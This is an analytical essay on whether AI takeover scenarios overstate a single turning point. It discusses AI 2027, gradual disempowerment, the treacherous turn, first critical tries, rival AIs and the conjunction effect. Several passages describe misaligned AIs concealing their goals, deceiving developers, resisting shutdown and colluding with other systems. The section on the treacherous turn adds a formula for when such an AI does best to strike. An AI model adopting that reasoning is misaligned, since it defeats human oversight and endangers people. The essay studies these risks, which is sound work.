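# Narrative bias toward single turning points in AI risk scenarios

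## AI takeover scenarios and the two suspected errors

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems hold decisive power and humans cannot take it back. Researchers who worry about this outcome often describe it in stories, which differ on how humans lose power. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, an AI system releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray, and most people die within hours. *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, opens with a gradual loss of control. Companies, police forces and legislatures hand their work to AI systems that are good at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits or reported crime. The figures look fine for a long time while people gradually lose their ability to steer society.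 Christiano writes that there may be no "discrete point" at which people agree that things have gone wrong.

Anyone who writes an AI takeover scenario has to decide whether and when the AI systems break from human control. A sharp break makes a better plot, so a reader may suspect that some authors include one for that reason. It is just as reasonable to suspect that a story of slow decline leaves out a sharp break that would really happen.

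### Scenarios, forecasts and some terms

A scenario is a step-by-step account of one possible future, which its author intends to be plausible but does not offer as the only forecast. A probability forecast gives the probability of an outcome that can later be checked, such as a 30% chance that an event happens by a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence on AI risks, lists the two as separate methods. Forecasting uses past and present data to predict events or trends, while scenario planning develops plausible futures and examines how risks arise in them.

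A forecaster can divide belief among a sudden takeover, a slow one and none at all, but a scenario author has to pick one path. Any such path is improbable as a whole. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance given the steps before it, the complete story has only about an 11% chance of coming true, even though the author chose the most likely event every time. Readers can easily miss this because people often judge a detailed combination of events more probable than one of its parts, which psychologists call the conjunction effect. Christiano warned about this in his essay: "Any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely."

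Some scenarios have little to do with forecasting. *AI Risk Concrete Stories*, a page on the online forum LessWrong, describes the genre as narratives that make abstract risks "more tangible and relatable". A story written for that purpose can differ from what its author expects to happen without anyone having made a mistake.

The villain, where there is one, is usually a misaligned AI, meaning a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misaligned" more broadly, to include systems misaligned with their users or with society. A misaligned AI defects when it acts against the people who oversee it, either openly, as by resisting shutdown, or secretly, as by giving them false information.

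Drift is the loss of human control through many small changes, none of them decisive alone, and it can happen without defection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a version in which human labour's share of national income falls toward zero while people stay well off through investments or state payments. The economy grows and looks healthy by the usual measures, but AI systems make more and more of the decisions, and humans lose the ability to direct resources toward their own ends. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this passive loss of control, but its chapter on loss of control deals with the active kind.

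A branch point is where a scenario's writers chose to split the story into alternative endings. It is often a human decision, such as the committee vote in *AI 2027*. Its position in the story does not establish when control was lost, though a reader can easily assume it does.

Some definitions assume suddenness from the start. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad in sum. An author who starts from Ord's definition will therefore find a decisive moment in every catastrophe. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, reports that the founding literature of AI safety mostly treated loss of control as a threshold that a system either crosses or does not. The paper itself treats it as a matter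 of degree.

### First defection, point of no return, visible climax

"The moment of takeover" can mean at least three different times: the first act of defection; the point of no return, after which humans could no longer reverse the outcome, whether or not anyone notices; and the visible climax, the most dramatic event in the story. *AI 2027* places the first defection in September 2027, the point of no return around the end of December 2027, and the climax, when the killing happens, in mid-2030, about two and a half years after the last plausible chance to prevent it.

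Kokotajlo had argued for distinguishing the point of no return from the dramatic events of a takeover several years earlier, in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). The essay defines the point a little more loosely, as the day "we lose most of our ability to reduce AI risk". Kokotajlo wrote that this could be the day an AI system builds swarms of tiny robots, but that it will probably come much earlier, perhaps when developers deploy the system or finish training it, or even years before that. The essay adds that the point of no return will probably be an extended period, rather than a single day, in which people gradually lose influence over the future.

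The essay's historical comparison shows how hard such a period is to date. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, and others could do little to change the course of events. In the year 1000 that outcome had still been open, so a point of no return lay somewhere in between. The growth of world output, which an economist might have watched, picked up strongly only around 1850. Kokotajlo warns against relying on the analogy, but it does show that an outcome can be settled long before the most conspicuous change, and without an obvious date.

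The times also need not all occur, or occur in that order. Christiano imagines an automated company that takes the money and runs, which is a dramatic defection, but society recovers from it. In another passage, military leaders issue an order and the automated forces ignore it. At this climax, the leaders discover that they had lost their power at some earlier time that nobody noticed. Pure drift may have a point of no return without a defection before it or a climax after it.

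The point of no return also depends on whose control is at stake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a group can lose control at a minor level but keep it at a higher one, and one group can lose control while another keeps it. In a takeover scenario, humanity as a whole loses control at the highest level. A story in which a company loses control of its own AI system has not yet reached that point, though the scene may read as if it had.

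When these times nearly coincide, a story has a decisive defection moment, which is a short period in which AI systems attempt a defection that would have failed earlier, and succeed.

### A measure of suddenness

Words like "sudden" and "gradual" are too loose to compare one story with another. A simple measure helps. Let c(t) be the chance that a takeover attempt at time t would succeed. If AI systems become more capable and humans depend on them more, c(t) will tend to rise from near 0 to near 1, and the question is how fast. A convenient shape for such a rise is the logistic curve:

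c(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here t0 is the time at which an attempt would have an even chance of succeeding, and k sets the steepness of the curve. Setting c(t) equal to a probability p and solving for t gives t = t0 + ln(p/(1 − p))/k. The logarithm is ln 9, or about 2.197, for p = 90% and about −2.197 for p = 10%. The climb from 10% to 90% therefore takes about 4.39/k.

With k = 4.39 per month, the climb takes one month. With k = 0.0915 per month it takes 48 months, or four years.

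| Time relative to t0 | c(t), one-month rise | c(t), four-year rise |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before | about 0% | 10% |
| 6 months before | about 0% | 37% |
| half a month before | 10% | 49% |
| t0 | 50% | 50% |
| half a month after | 90% | 51% |
| 6 months after | about 100% | 63% |
| 24 months after | about 100% | 90% |

Both curves cross 50%, but only the steep one has a distinct turning point, which a historian could date to the month. On that curve, an attempt six months before t0 is hopeless, and one six months after is nearly certain to work. On the slow curve, the probability of success changes by about two percentage points in the month around t0, much as it does in the months on either side.

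The curve describes the opportunity for a takeover, while a story also includes the attempt. An AI system facing the slow curve might wait for years and then strike in one afternoon. The AI in *AI 2027* holds off from a coup in December 2027 because humans could still likely "pull the plug". So the reader can infer very little from the date of a strike about whether c(t) rose over a month or over four years. To judge that, the reader needs to know how the same attempt would have gone earlier.

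For drift without any takeover attempt, c(t) should be replaced by its nearest equivalent, the chance that humans who made a serious effort at time t could regain control. That chance determines when the point of no return occurs, and it can also collapse within a month or decline over years.

Nobody can measure either of these curves today. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write down a related quantity, the capability of AI systems minus the capacity of humans to control them, but add that neither term has an agreed measure. The measure used here is useful mainly because a probability has a definite meaning, so two authors who disagree about c(t) know what they are disagreeing about.

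Real curves need not be smooth or rise steadily. A security improvement or a successful shutdown would push c(t) down. Christiano expects an unrecoverable failure to come during a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, which suggests a curve with spikes. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios show societies sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Once people organise and resist, the path may branch, reverse or jump. Kasirzadeh's slow pathway, which she calls accumulative, is also uneven and ends at a threshold. Small disruptions weaken society, with partial recoveries along the way, until a triggering event brings an irreversible collapse.

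### The errors, and what would show them

The first suspected error is to present a gradual rise as a sudden break. The author has reason to expect something like the four-year curve but writes a story that follows the one-month curve. The second is to describe a real threshold so vaguely that no reader can find it. In this case, the author has reason to expect a steep curve but describes only a general worsening.

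An exchange in the comments on Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* comes close to a documented case of the second error. The researcher Carl Shulman complained that the essay's wording systematically misled readers into thinking that no robot armies seize control in its scenarios, and cited a Vox article whose author seemed to have read it that way. Christiano (2019) agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and conceded that the first story was "misleading" in that the period of drift could look pretty brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover perhaps about a year later. Few readers would have guessed that from the text. Christiano focused on the last period in which anyone could have acted because, by the time robot armies are killing people, it is far too late. In the terms used above, Christiano was writing about the approach to the point of no return,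 and Shulman wanted readers to see the climax and the state of the world after it.

That exchange lets us compare an author's stated expectation with the author's story. A gap between the two is one of two things that would count as evidence of bias. The relevant expectation is how a takeover would go if it happened, since an author may not expect one at all. Christiano's median expectation in 2019 was that people would avoid catastrophe altogether. It also matters whether the author discloses the gap, because readers can then correct for it. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano says that the story departs from his expectations and places it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of several dimensions, including how competently society handles AI.

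A collection of scenarios can overrepresent sudden breaks even when each scenario faithfully reflects its author's beliefs. Suppose every author thinks a takeover, if it happened, would have a 60% chance of involving a sudden break, and each writes about the most likely path. Every published scenario would then contain a sudden break, and people who learn about the subject from these scenarios would never read about takeovers without one, which the authors consider 40% likely. Counting sudden breaks in published scenarios therefore cannot show that authors are biased without also knowing what they believe.

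The other kind of evidence is a gap between the stories and actual events. *AI 2027* has one American company dominating the race, but *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up scenario on the blog of the group behind it, noted that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. One miss like this is weak evidence, since any detailed story will get things wrong. The misses would start to look like narrative bias if many stories erred in the same direction, such as by depicting fewer actors or sharper breaks than actually occurred. For now, only the early parts of the stories can be checked this way, because no AI takeover has happened.

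## Arguments for and against a single decisive moment

Whether a sharp break distorts a story depends on the reasons for expecting one. An author with good reasons may be describing what they honestly expect, even if the break also helps the plot.

### The treacherous turn

The best-known argument for a sudden break is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI behaves well while it is weak, because its developers would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough to win, it attacks without warning. Bostrom imagines careful developers who test the system in a sealed-off computing environment, or sandbox, and let it out because it behaves so well there. *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, gives two reasons for the change in behaviour. Past a certain level of capability, the AI can take what it wants by force instead of trading for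 it, and it can resist its operators' attempts to shut it down or change its goals.

The argument for a single decisive moment has four premises: the AI's goals conflict with those of its developers, it can foresee that an early defection would fail, it can hide the conflict in the meantime, and it eventually becomes strong enough to win. The third premise matters most, because without concealment the developers learn of the conflict while they can still do something about it.

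None of these premises is about how fast the AI gets stronger, so the argument supports a sudden attack but not a sudden rise in c(t), the chance that an attack would succeed.

The speed of the rise does affect whether anyone gets a warning, as a small model shows. Suppose the AI values a successful takeover at 1 and everything else at 0, and that developers replace it or discover its goals at a rate of h per month. If it waits, c(t) grows at the proportional rate k(1 − c) on the logistic curve, while its chance of still being around to use the opportunity shrinks at the rate h. It does best to strike when the two rates are equal, which happens at

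c* = 1 − h/k

With h at 5% a month, an AI on the one-month curve (k = 4.39) waits until its chance of success is about 99%. On the four-year curve (k = 0.0915), it strikes when its chance is about 45%, so it fails more often than it succeeds. If h is larger than k, waiting never helps, and the AI strikes at once even if its chance of success is very low.

Slow growth thus tends to bring failed attempts that humans can learn from, but only if the AI is in real danger of replacement. If h falls to 0.5% a month, even the AI on the slow curve waits until its chance of success is about 95%. The AIs in *AI 2027* are in a similar position by 2030. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that they are "not in a rush". They already run nearly everything, and want to be sure they can survive without humans before they act.

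The model is crude. An AI that gets some value from obeying would wait for better odds, and one that overestimates its own strength would attack too early.

### The first critical try

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a second argument, that developers must get alignment right the first time they run an AI at a dangerous level of intelligence. He calls this the "first critical try" and argues that if they fail, everyone dies and nobody can try again. The argument depends on the assumptions that AI systems can improve too fast for people to react, that a sufficiently capable one could overpower humanity, and that what developers learn from safe systems will not carry over well enough to dangerous ones. To illustrate how an AI could overpower humanity, Yudkowsky describes one that emails DNA sequences to a laboratory supplier and persuades someone to mix the resulting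 proteins, which then build tiny machines.

The argument depends on this last assumption. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, shows in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) that having no second try implies little by itself. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because the water could contain deadly poison, but nobody worries because that is so unlikely. People also sometimes get hard things right the first time, as with the moon landing, if they can practise under similar enough conditions.

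Yudkowsky gives reasons to expect that an AI's behavior before the decisive moment will be a poor guide to its behavior afterward. Some problems, such as deliberate deception of the developers, may appear only in very capable systems. If deception falls in the middle of the order in which such problems appear, about half of them will first appear after it. An AI may also behave differently because it knows that the stakes have changed. Yudkowsky returns to this point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where he notes that lending someone ten dollars does not tell you whether you can trust them with a billion.

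The 2026 essay also makes clear that a single try need not be a single moment. Its main example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France began to build in 1929. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest in 1940, and France fell before it could apply what it had learned. France had prepared for eleven years, and the German battalions crossed the border one after another, but in Yudkowsky's view everything France tried "collectively formed a single shot". Yudkowsky treats the speed of events as a separate difficulty. The first critical try is therefore grounds for expecting a point of no return, which could be spread over months, but not for expecting a sudden break.

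Replies to the essay discussed how many critical tries there would be. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt named several candidates: the whole process of handing safety research over to AI systems, the first time those systems could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence they later build. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, assigned some probability of irrecoverable catastrophe to each level of capability, and argued that preparation with weaker systems can substantially lower that probability. Kokotajlo treated "first" as a matter of degree that depends on how much a try differs from earlier ones. Kokotajlo expects several critical tries because each generation of AI will build the next, and pointed out that two independent tries, each with a one-third chance of failure, carry about a 56% chance of at least one failure.

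A story can have a decisive moment even when the risk is spread over several stages. Suppose AI development passes through five dangerous levels, each with a 10% chance of irrecoverable failure if the earlier ones went well. The total risk is about 41%, the same as for a single gamble with a 41% chance of failure. In any story that ends in catastrophe, exactly one of the five levels fails, and an author can fairly call it decisive, but not imply that people at the time could have picked it out from the other four.

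Some researchers find gradual progress reassuring. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that developers do not need methods that worked on GPT-3 to work on GPT-5.4, because they only need to handle the change from one model to the next. It adds that, at the time of writing, the sharp gain in capability that Yudkowsky expected had not happened. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, makes a similar point in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, saying that developers can evolve their safeguards "incrementally with our models". A critic of the LessWrong essay replied that, even with small steps, developers still rely on a smarter opponent not to act before they have updated their defences.

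The record so far does little to settle whether there will be a single decisive moment, since both sides would expect a run of survivable steps before a dangerous one. It is evidence against very abrupt jumps from weak systems, but is weaker evidence about the step at which AI systems could win. Christiano, long the best-known defender of a gradual transition, now gives it only a 40% chance, according to another participant in the same discussion. He defines a gradual transition as one in which the economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year.

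### A lead of months and access to government

In *AI 2027*, AI systems take over the research that improves them and go from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. How much a lead matters depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every twelve months, a developer three months ahead has AI that is about 19% more capable than its rivals'. If it doubles every month, the same lead makes the developer's AI eight times as capable. The case for a single decisive moment therefore depends on strong feedback from better AI to faster AI research. If the feedback is weak, the leader is only slightly ahead and rivals can still constrain it.

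The leader must also turn better research into power over the physical world. This takes time even in *AI 2027*, where robot factories grow rapidly in 2028, after the burst of research in 2027. Building chip factories, weapons and supply chains could spread the rise of c(t) over years even if research raced ahead.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set out the conditions for a takeover of this kind as a fault tree, a diagram that safety engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of failures. All of the following must hold:

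- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- Somebody builds an AI that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Containment can include other AI systems that stop the dangerous one. Barrett and Baum add that the first system might gain a lasting advantage, so that no later system could stop it. This is the strongest reason for a scenario to emphasize a small lead. But the tree doesn't specify timing, so all six conditions could become true over a week or over twenty years.

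Access to government could magnify a lead. In Lifland's account, companies cooperate with the state because they want its protection and do not want to be caught hiding what their systems can do. Their AI systems spread through the government until the officials who formally approve decisions have little real power. This would produce a single winner only if the state depended on one supplier, or on several whose systems would act together, and officials could no longer overrule the advice they get.

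The AI's power comes from dependence on it, which usually takes time to develop. A government can sign an exclusive contract in an afternoon, but it may need years to hand over the work of its ministries. The signing makes a good scene and has an exact date, so an author could easily mistake it for the point of no return. The case for one winner is also weaker if several companies stay close in AI development, and Lifland has since changed his mind about a single leading company.

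### Accumulation and its threshold

The case against a single decisive moment begins with Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risk from AI. On the decisive path, one superintelligence reaches every important part of society, and each resource it acquires helps it acquire more. On the accumulative path, many AI systems cause local disruptions, which spread within particular parts of the economy, politics and the military and then begin to make each other worse. Society gradually loses the ability to repair itself, so a shock it could once have absorbed can set off the final collapse.

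Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, AI-generated falsehoods have ruined public debate, and surveillance has destroyed trust in institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Markets crash and riots break out. Governments that no longer trust each other fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

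The scenario shows that gradual causes can end in an event as dramatic as a robot uprising, in this case a blackout. A story that began with the blackout would miss most of what caused the collapse. The scenario is weaker as evidence about AI takeover, because civilisation breaks down without any AI system gaining decisive power. It is also unclear whether the breakdown would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic did spread worldwide, but the world also recovered from it.

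Kasirzadeh's criticism of Ord is partly about wording. Ord writes that an existential catastrophe "must by its very nature be the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh objects that this framing leads people to look for abrupt events and overlook slow ones. That is a fair warning to scenario authors, but Ord's sentence defines a catastrophe by its importance without limiting how long it can take, and Kasirzadeh notes that Ord elsewhere describes climate change as a gradual process. We can't infer from either Ord's definition or Kasirzadeh's alternative how quickly humanity would lose control.

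The philosopher Adam Bales links accumulation and takeover more closely. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) considers how harms such as cyberattacks, disinformation and unemployment could combine. Inequality could cause unrest, repeated emergencies could exhaust public institutions, rich people could insulate themselves from the damage and see no need to act, and false information could prevent agreement on what to do. A takeover attempt that would fail in a healthy society might succeed in one weakened in these ways. In terms of the curve, c(t) rises even if the AI systems have not improved, because the humans who would resist them have become weaker.

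Bales openly assumes most of what makes the early part of this path gradual: no single actor dominates the world, change is slow enough for humans to engage with, and no AI agent pursues its goals without limit. Bales does not argue for these assumptions and allows that they may stop holding later. The paper therefore shows where a gradual path could lead but leaves open how likely the world is to start on one.

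One of Yudkowsky's examples combines a slow cause with a sudden result. Investigators' best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked inside the Mars Observer spacecraft during its eleven-month flight in 1992 and 1993, went undetected, and exploded when the engine restarted. On this explanation, a full account of the loss would include both the leak and the explosion. One reader of the essay suggested treating all such failures as a race between how fast a system goes off course and how fast its controllers can correct it. This description also fits drift, in which problems grow a little faster than people can fix them.

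### Rivals that check one another, and defections that fail

If several developers have AI systems of nearly equal strength, no one system may ever be able to take over alone. Carlsmith thinks this is worth working towards. But if a company needs systems B, C and D to restrain system A, the four together may be able to defeat humanity. The risk then depends mainly on whether they can cooperate and whether they would choose to.

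Yudkowsky expects that superintelligent systems could negotiate a deal that served all of them and left humans out. That follows only if humans have failed to align any of the systems that matter. Carlsmith is less pessimistic about weaker systems, which might have no private channel for planning. Humans could also rely partly on ordinary software, AI tools that do not pursue goals of their own, and technologies that favour the defender.

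AI systems can act together without planning to. Carlsmith points out that a war or natural disaster could give many of them a better chance at the same moment. One visible defection could also prompt others to join in, either for a share of the gains or because they expect humans to tighten security afterwards. If two systems escape human control six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if the escapes are only days apart, people may not be able to deal with either.

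The similarity between the systems also matters. Suppose a takeover needs five systems to defect in the same month, and each has a 10% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all five defect is 1 in 100,000. If they are copies of one model and respond to events identically, the chance is 10%. Having five companies with separate products therefore offers little protection if all the products have inherited the same flaw.

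Failed defections are the other main reason to doubt a single decisive moment. Marks argued in an earlier exchange that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to learn. A story that jumps from perfect obedience to total victory leaves out the clumsy attempts that might come between. But developers who punish the attempts they catch may be selecting for systems that hide better. Catching a defection helps only if developers find its cause and check that the fix still works in more capable systems.

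A reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have only one shot. A second reader replied that this is true of both sides in any war, and that each side only needs to make fewer mistakes than the other. The second reader also doubted that a failed attempt would lead humans to prevent later ones permanently. So in an accurate scenario, the AI systems might fail several times before they succeed, or an initial failure might make humans safer for decades.

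### When each depiction is accurate

Four conditions affect whether a sharp break belongs in the story.

| Condition | Favours a sharp break | Favours drift or repeated setbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI power grows faster than people can respond | People have time to notice and correct problems |
| Concentration | One system, or many copies of it, could win alone | Power stays spread among rivals and humans |
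| Secrecy | AI systems hide their goals and preparations | Developers catch early attempts and find the cause |
| Correlation | Many systems defect within a short time | Defections are far apart or work against each other |

A story can justify a sharp break without all four. Great speed is enough to make c(t) steep, and a war or blackout can do the same in a society that is already fragile. A sudden and successful defection usually needs secrecy and either one dominant system or several that act at about the same time. If growth is slow, power is dispersed and AI systems have no hidden aims, drift is the more accurate depiction, since people can hand over control piece by piece to systems that never rebel.

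The hardest case for an author is one in which AI systems gain power slowly, hide their intentions, and act in correlated ways. Human control weakens over several years while the systems continue to cooperate, and then many of them defect in the same week. The story should include that week, but it should also include an earlier scene in which the same defection would have failed, and give some indication of how much the odds of success changed in between.

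## How detail changes judgments of probability

A story in which AI systems hide their plans for three years and then defect in the same week contains many separate claims about the future, and each one can only lower the probability of the whole. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

because every future that contains both A and B also contains A. If there is a 10% chance of an AI takeover by 2040, the chance of a takeover by 2040 that begins with a cyberattack is at most 10%. This is true even if a cyberattack is an excellent way to start a takeover, since the 10% already includes the takeovers that start with one.

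People who accept that adding detail to a story cannot make it more probable often judge a particular story more probable when detail is added. This conjunction effect gives some reason to suspect that scenario authors and their readers overrate the probability of scenarios with convincing detail. It is less clear that the effect favours scenarios with sharp breaks.

### Forecasts for 1983

*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports a test of 115 professional forecasters at an international forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were analysts in industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland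 and that the two superpowers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and suspension together.

Students made the same mistake on a smaller scale. In April 1982, 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, again in two groups, estimated the probability of several events happening the following year. One group gave an average probability of 2.2% to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. The other gave 3.1% to a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

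Each person saw only one version. Yudkowsky points out in *Conjunction Fallacy* that this rules out a common excuse, that people read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", because those who judged the suspension alone had no invasion to compare it with. It also means that no single forecaster broke the rule. Someone who reads about an invasion of Poland may learn of a route to a diplomatic break that had not occurred to them, and could reasonably raise their estimate. In that case, the other group guessed too low. The two averages cannot both be right, but we don't know which one is wrong.

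The same doubt applies to AI scenarios. If *AI 2027* makes a reader think a takeover is more likely, it may have misled them or shown them something they had overlooked.

Detail is especially persuasive when it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey, and asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The combination was the choice of 58%. They then gave other students a version in which the age belonged to an unrelated man, Mr G. Only 29% of these students thought the combination of Mr F.'s heart attack and Mr G.'s age was more probable than the heart attack alone. The heart attack and the age were each as probable as before, but they were no longer linked.

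A motive has a similar effect. Other students read about John P., a mild-mannered importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible conclusions of a police investigation into him by likelihood. One possibility was that he had killed an employee, and half of the students were also told the motive, which was to stop the employee from talking to the police. Of the students given the motive, 50% ranked the killing as more likely than John P. being a drug addict, compared with only 23% of the others, even though a killing with no stated motive could have happened for any reason, including revenge or self-defence.

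Tversky and Kahneman found that people tend to judge an act more probable when given a motive that explains it reasonably well, seems fairly likely in itself and does not immediately come to mind. A misaligned AI that attacks its developers because they are about to replace it has such a motive, at least for readers new to the subject. The statement that an AI attacks its developers must be at least as probable as the version with the motive, but it may well sound less probable.

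Yudkowsky's lesson for futurists in *Burdensome Details*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, is that readers should feel each added detail as a burden on the story and ask how the author could know it. One example is a forecast in which China refuses to abide by an international agreement on nanotechnology and an arms race follows. Yudkowsky asks how the forecaster knows it will be China. A reader of an AI scenario can similarly ask how its author knows the month in which a coup will happen.

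The essay also suggests that readers measure the improbability of each detail in bits and add them up. A detail with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits. A detail with an even chance adds 1 bit and a one-in-sixteen detail adds 4, so the pair comes to 5 bits, or one chance in 32. Someone who averages the two instead will find the pair more plausible than the less likely detail alone.

The calculation is only right if the reader estimates the probability of each detail on the assumption that the earlier ones have come true. Suppose an invasion of Poland and a break in relations each had a 1% chance. The chance of both would be much higher than 1 in 10,000, because an invasion could easily cause a break. A reader who treats every step as independent will reject good causal stories along with bad ones.

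### The dispute over wording

Critics have argued that the wording of the questions produces much of the effect. They usually discuss Linda, a character Tversky and Kahneman invented. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

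The psychologist Ralph Hertwig objected that "and" can join two groups instead of picking out their overlap. People who say they invited friends and colleagues to a party do not mean only the colleagues who are also friends. In an experiment in Munich, Hertwig asked students how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted various descriptions. The average was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but the less ambiguous wording "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement" removed the effect, with an average of 125.

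The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer proposed that people reason better about numbers of cases than about probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman's own data give this some support. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group a higher percentage. That share fell to 25% when the question was how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when the students also estimated how many were over 55.

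Hertwig and Kahneman then agreed to run experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. They reported this "adversarial collaboration" in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Each group of participants estimated how many of 100 women like Linda fitted one description. Hertwig proposed the wording "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which hardly anyone could read as an either-or. He expected the conjunction effect to vanish with this wording, while Kahneman expected it to survive.

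The effect survived in Experiment 1, where each participant also judged one filler item, an extra category such as high school teachers. Hertwig suspected the filler was distorting the answers, so Experiment 2 had none. The effect then disappeared with the new phrase but remained with the plain "and". Kahneman suspected people think more analytically about a category they see by itself. In Experiment 3, participants therefore ranked the target along with five fillers before giving numbers, and the effect appeared with both phrases.

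Neither side had predicted this pattern. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" is only one cause of the effect, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people stop judging by resemblance. They agreed that fillers make people compare categories and that comparison makes the effect more likely, but they did not agree on why.

Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) ran a larger replication, reported in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They recruited 1,032 people online, published their plan in advance and used no fillers. In the Linda problem, the effect appeared with both phrases and was about equally large, contrary to what Experiment 2 would suggest. The table gives the average estimates out of 100.

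| Description of Linda | Experiment 1 (one filler) | Experiment 2 (no filler) | Experiment 3 (five fillers) | Replication (no filler) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 | 9.9 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 | 18.8 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 | 19.6 |

But Chandrashekar and colleagues found no effect for James, a second character from the 2001 experiments. James has bohemian parents and a gift for comedy, and dropped out of college to learn crafts in Asia. Participants thought that 18 in 100 people like him were Republicans, and 15 in 100 were both Republicans and artists. One possible reason is that the description did not fit an artist very well. On average, participants guessed that only 36 in 100 people like James were artists, whereas 58 in 100 people like Linda were feminists.

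Ambiguous wording cannot explain the whole effect, but the effect is less general than the Linda problem suggests. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had built their problems to produce errors, and that the error rates do not measure how common such errors are in ordinary life. An added detail seems to make a story more convincing only if it closely fits what people already believe. The same scene in an AI scenario could therefore make the story more convincing to one reader and less convincing to another, depending on how each pictures AI.

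The frequency results are also hard to apply to takeovers. In a survey of 100 real men, it is easy to see that those over 55 with heart attacks are a subset of those with heart attacks. With takeovers, readers would have to imagine 100 futures to count, and an ordinary scenario doesn't prompt them to. If they did, they might notice that the futures with a coup in one particular month are only some of the futures with a coup.

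### Support theory and unpacking

Most experiments on the conjunction effect add a detail and so change the event. Another line of research keeps the event the same and changes only the description. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained the results with a theory that they set out in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, according to how much evidence each description brings to mind. If s(H) is the support for a hypothesis H and s(A) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of H is

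s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Listing ways an outcome could happen can raise its judged probability without adding evidence about how likely those ways are. Suppose "AI takeover" has a support of 1 and "no AI takeover" has a support of 4, so the judged probability of takeover is 20%. If a writer lists several ways a takeover could happen, and the list raises its support to 2, the judged probability rises to 33%. If another writer then lists ways humans could keep control, and that list raises the support for "no AI takeover" to 8, the judged probability of takeover falls back to 20%.

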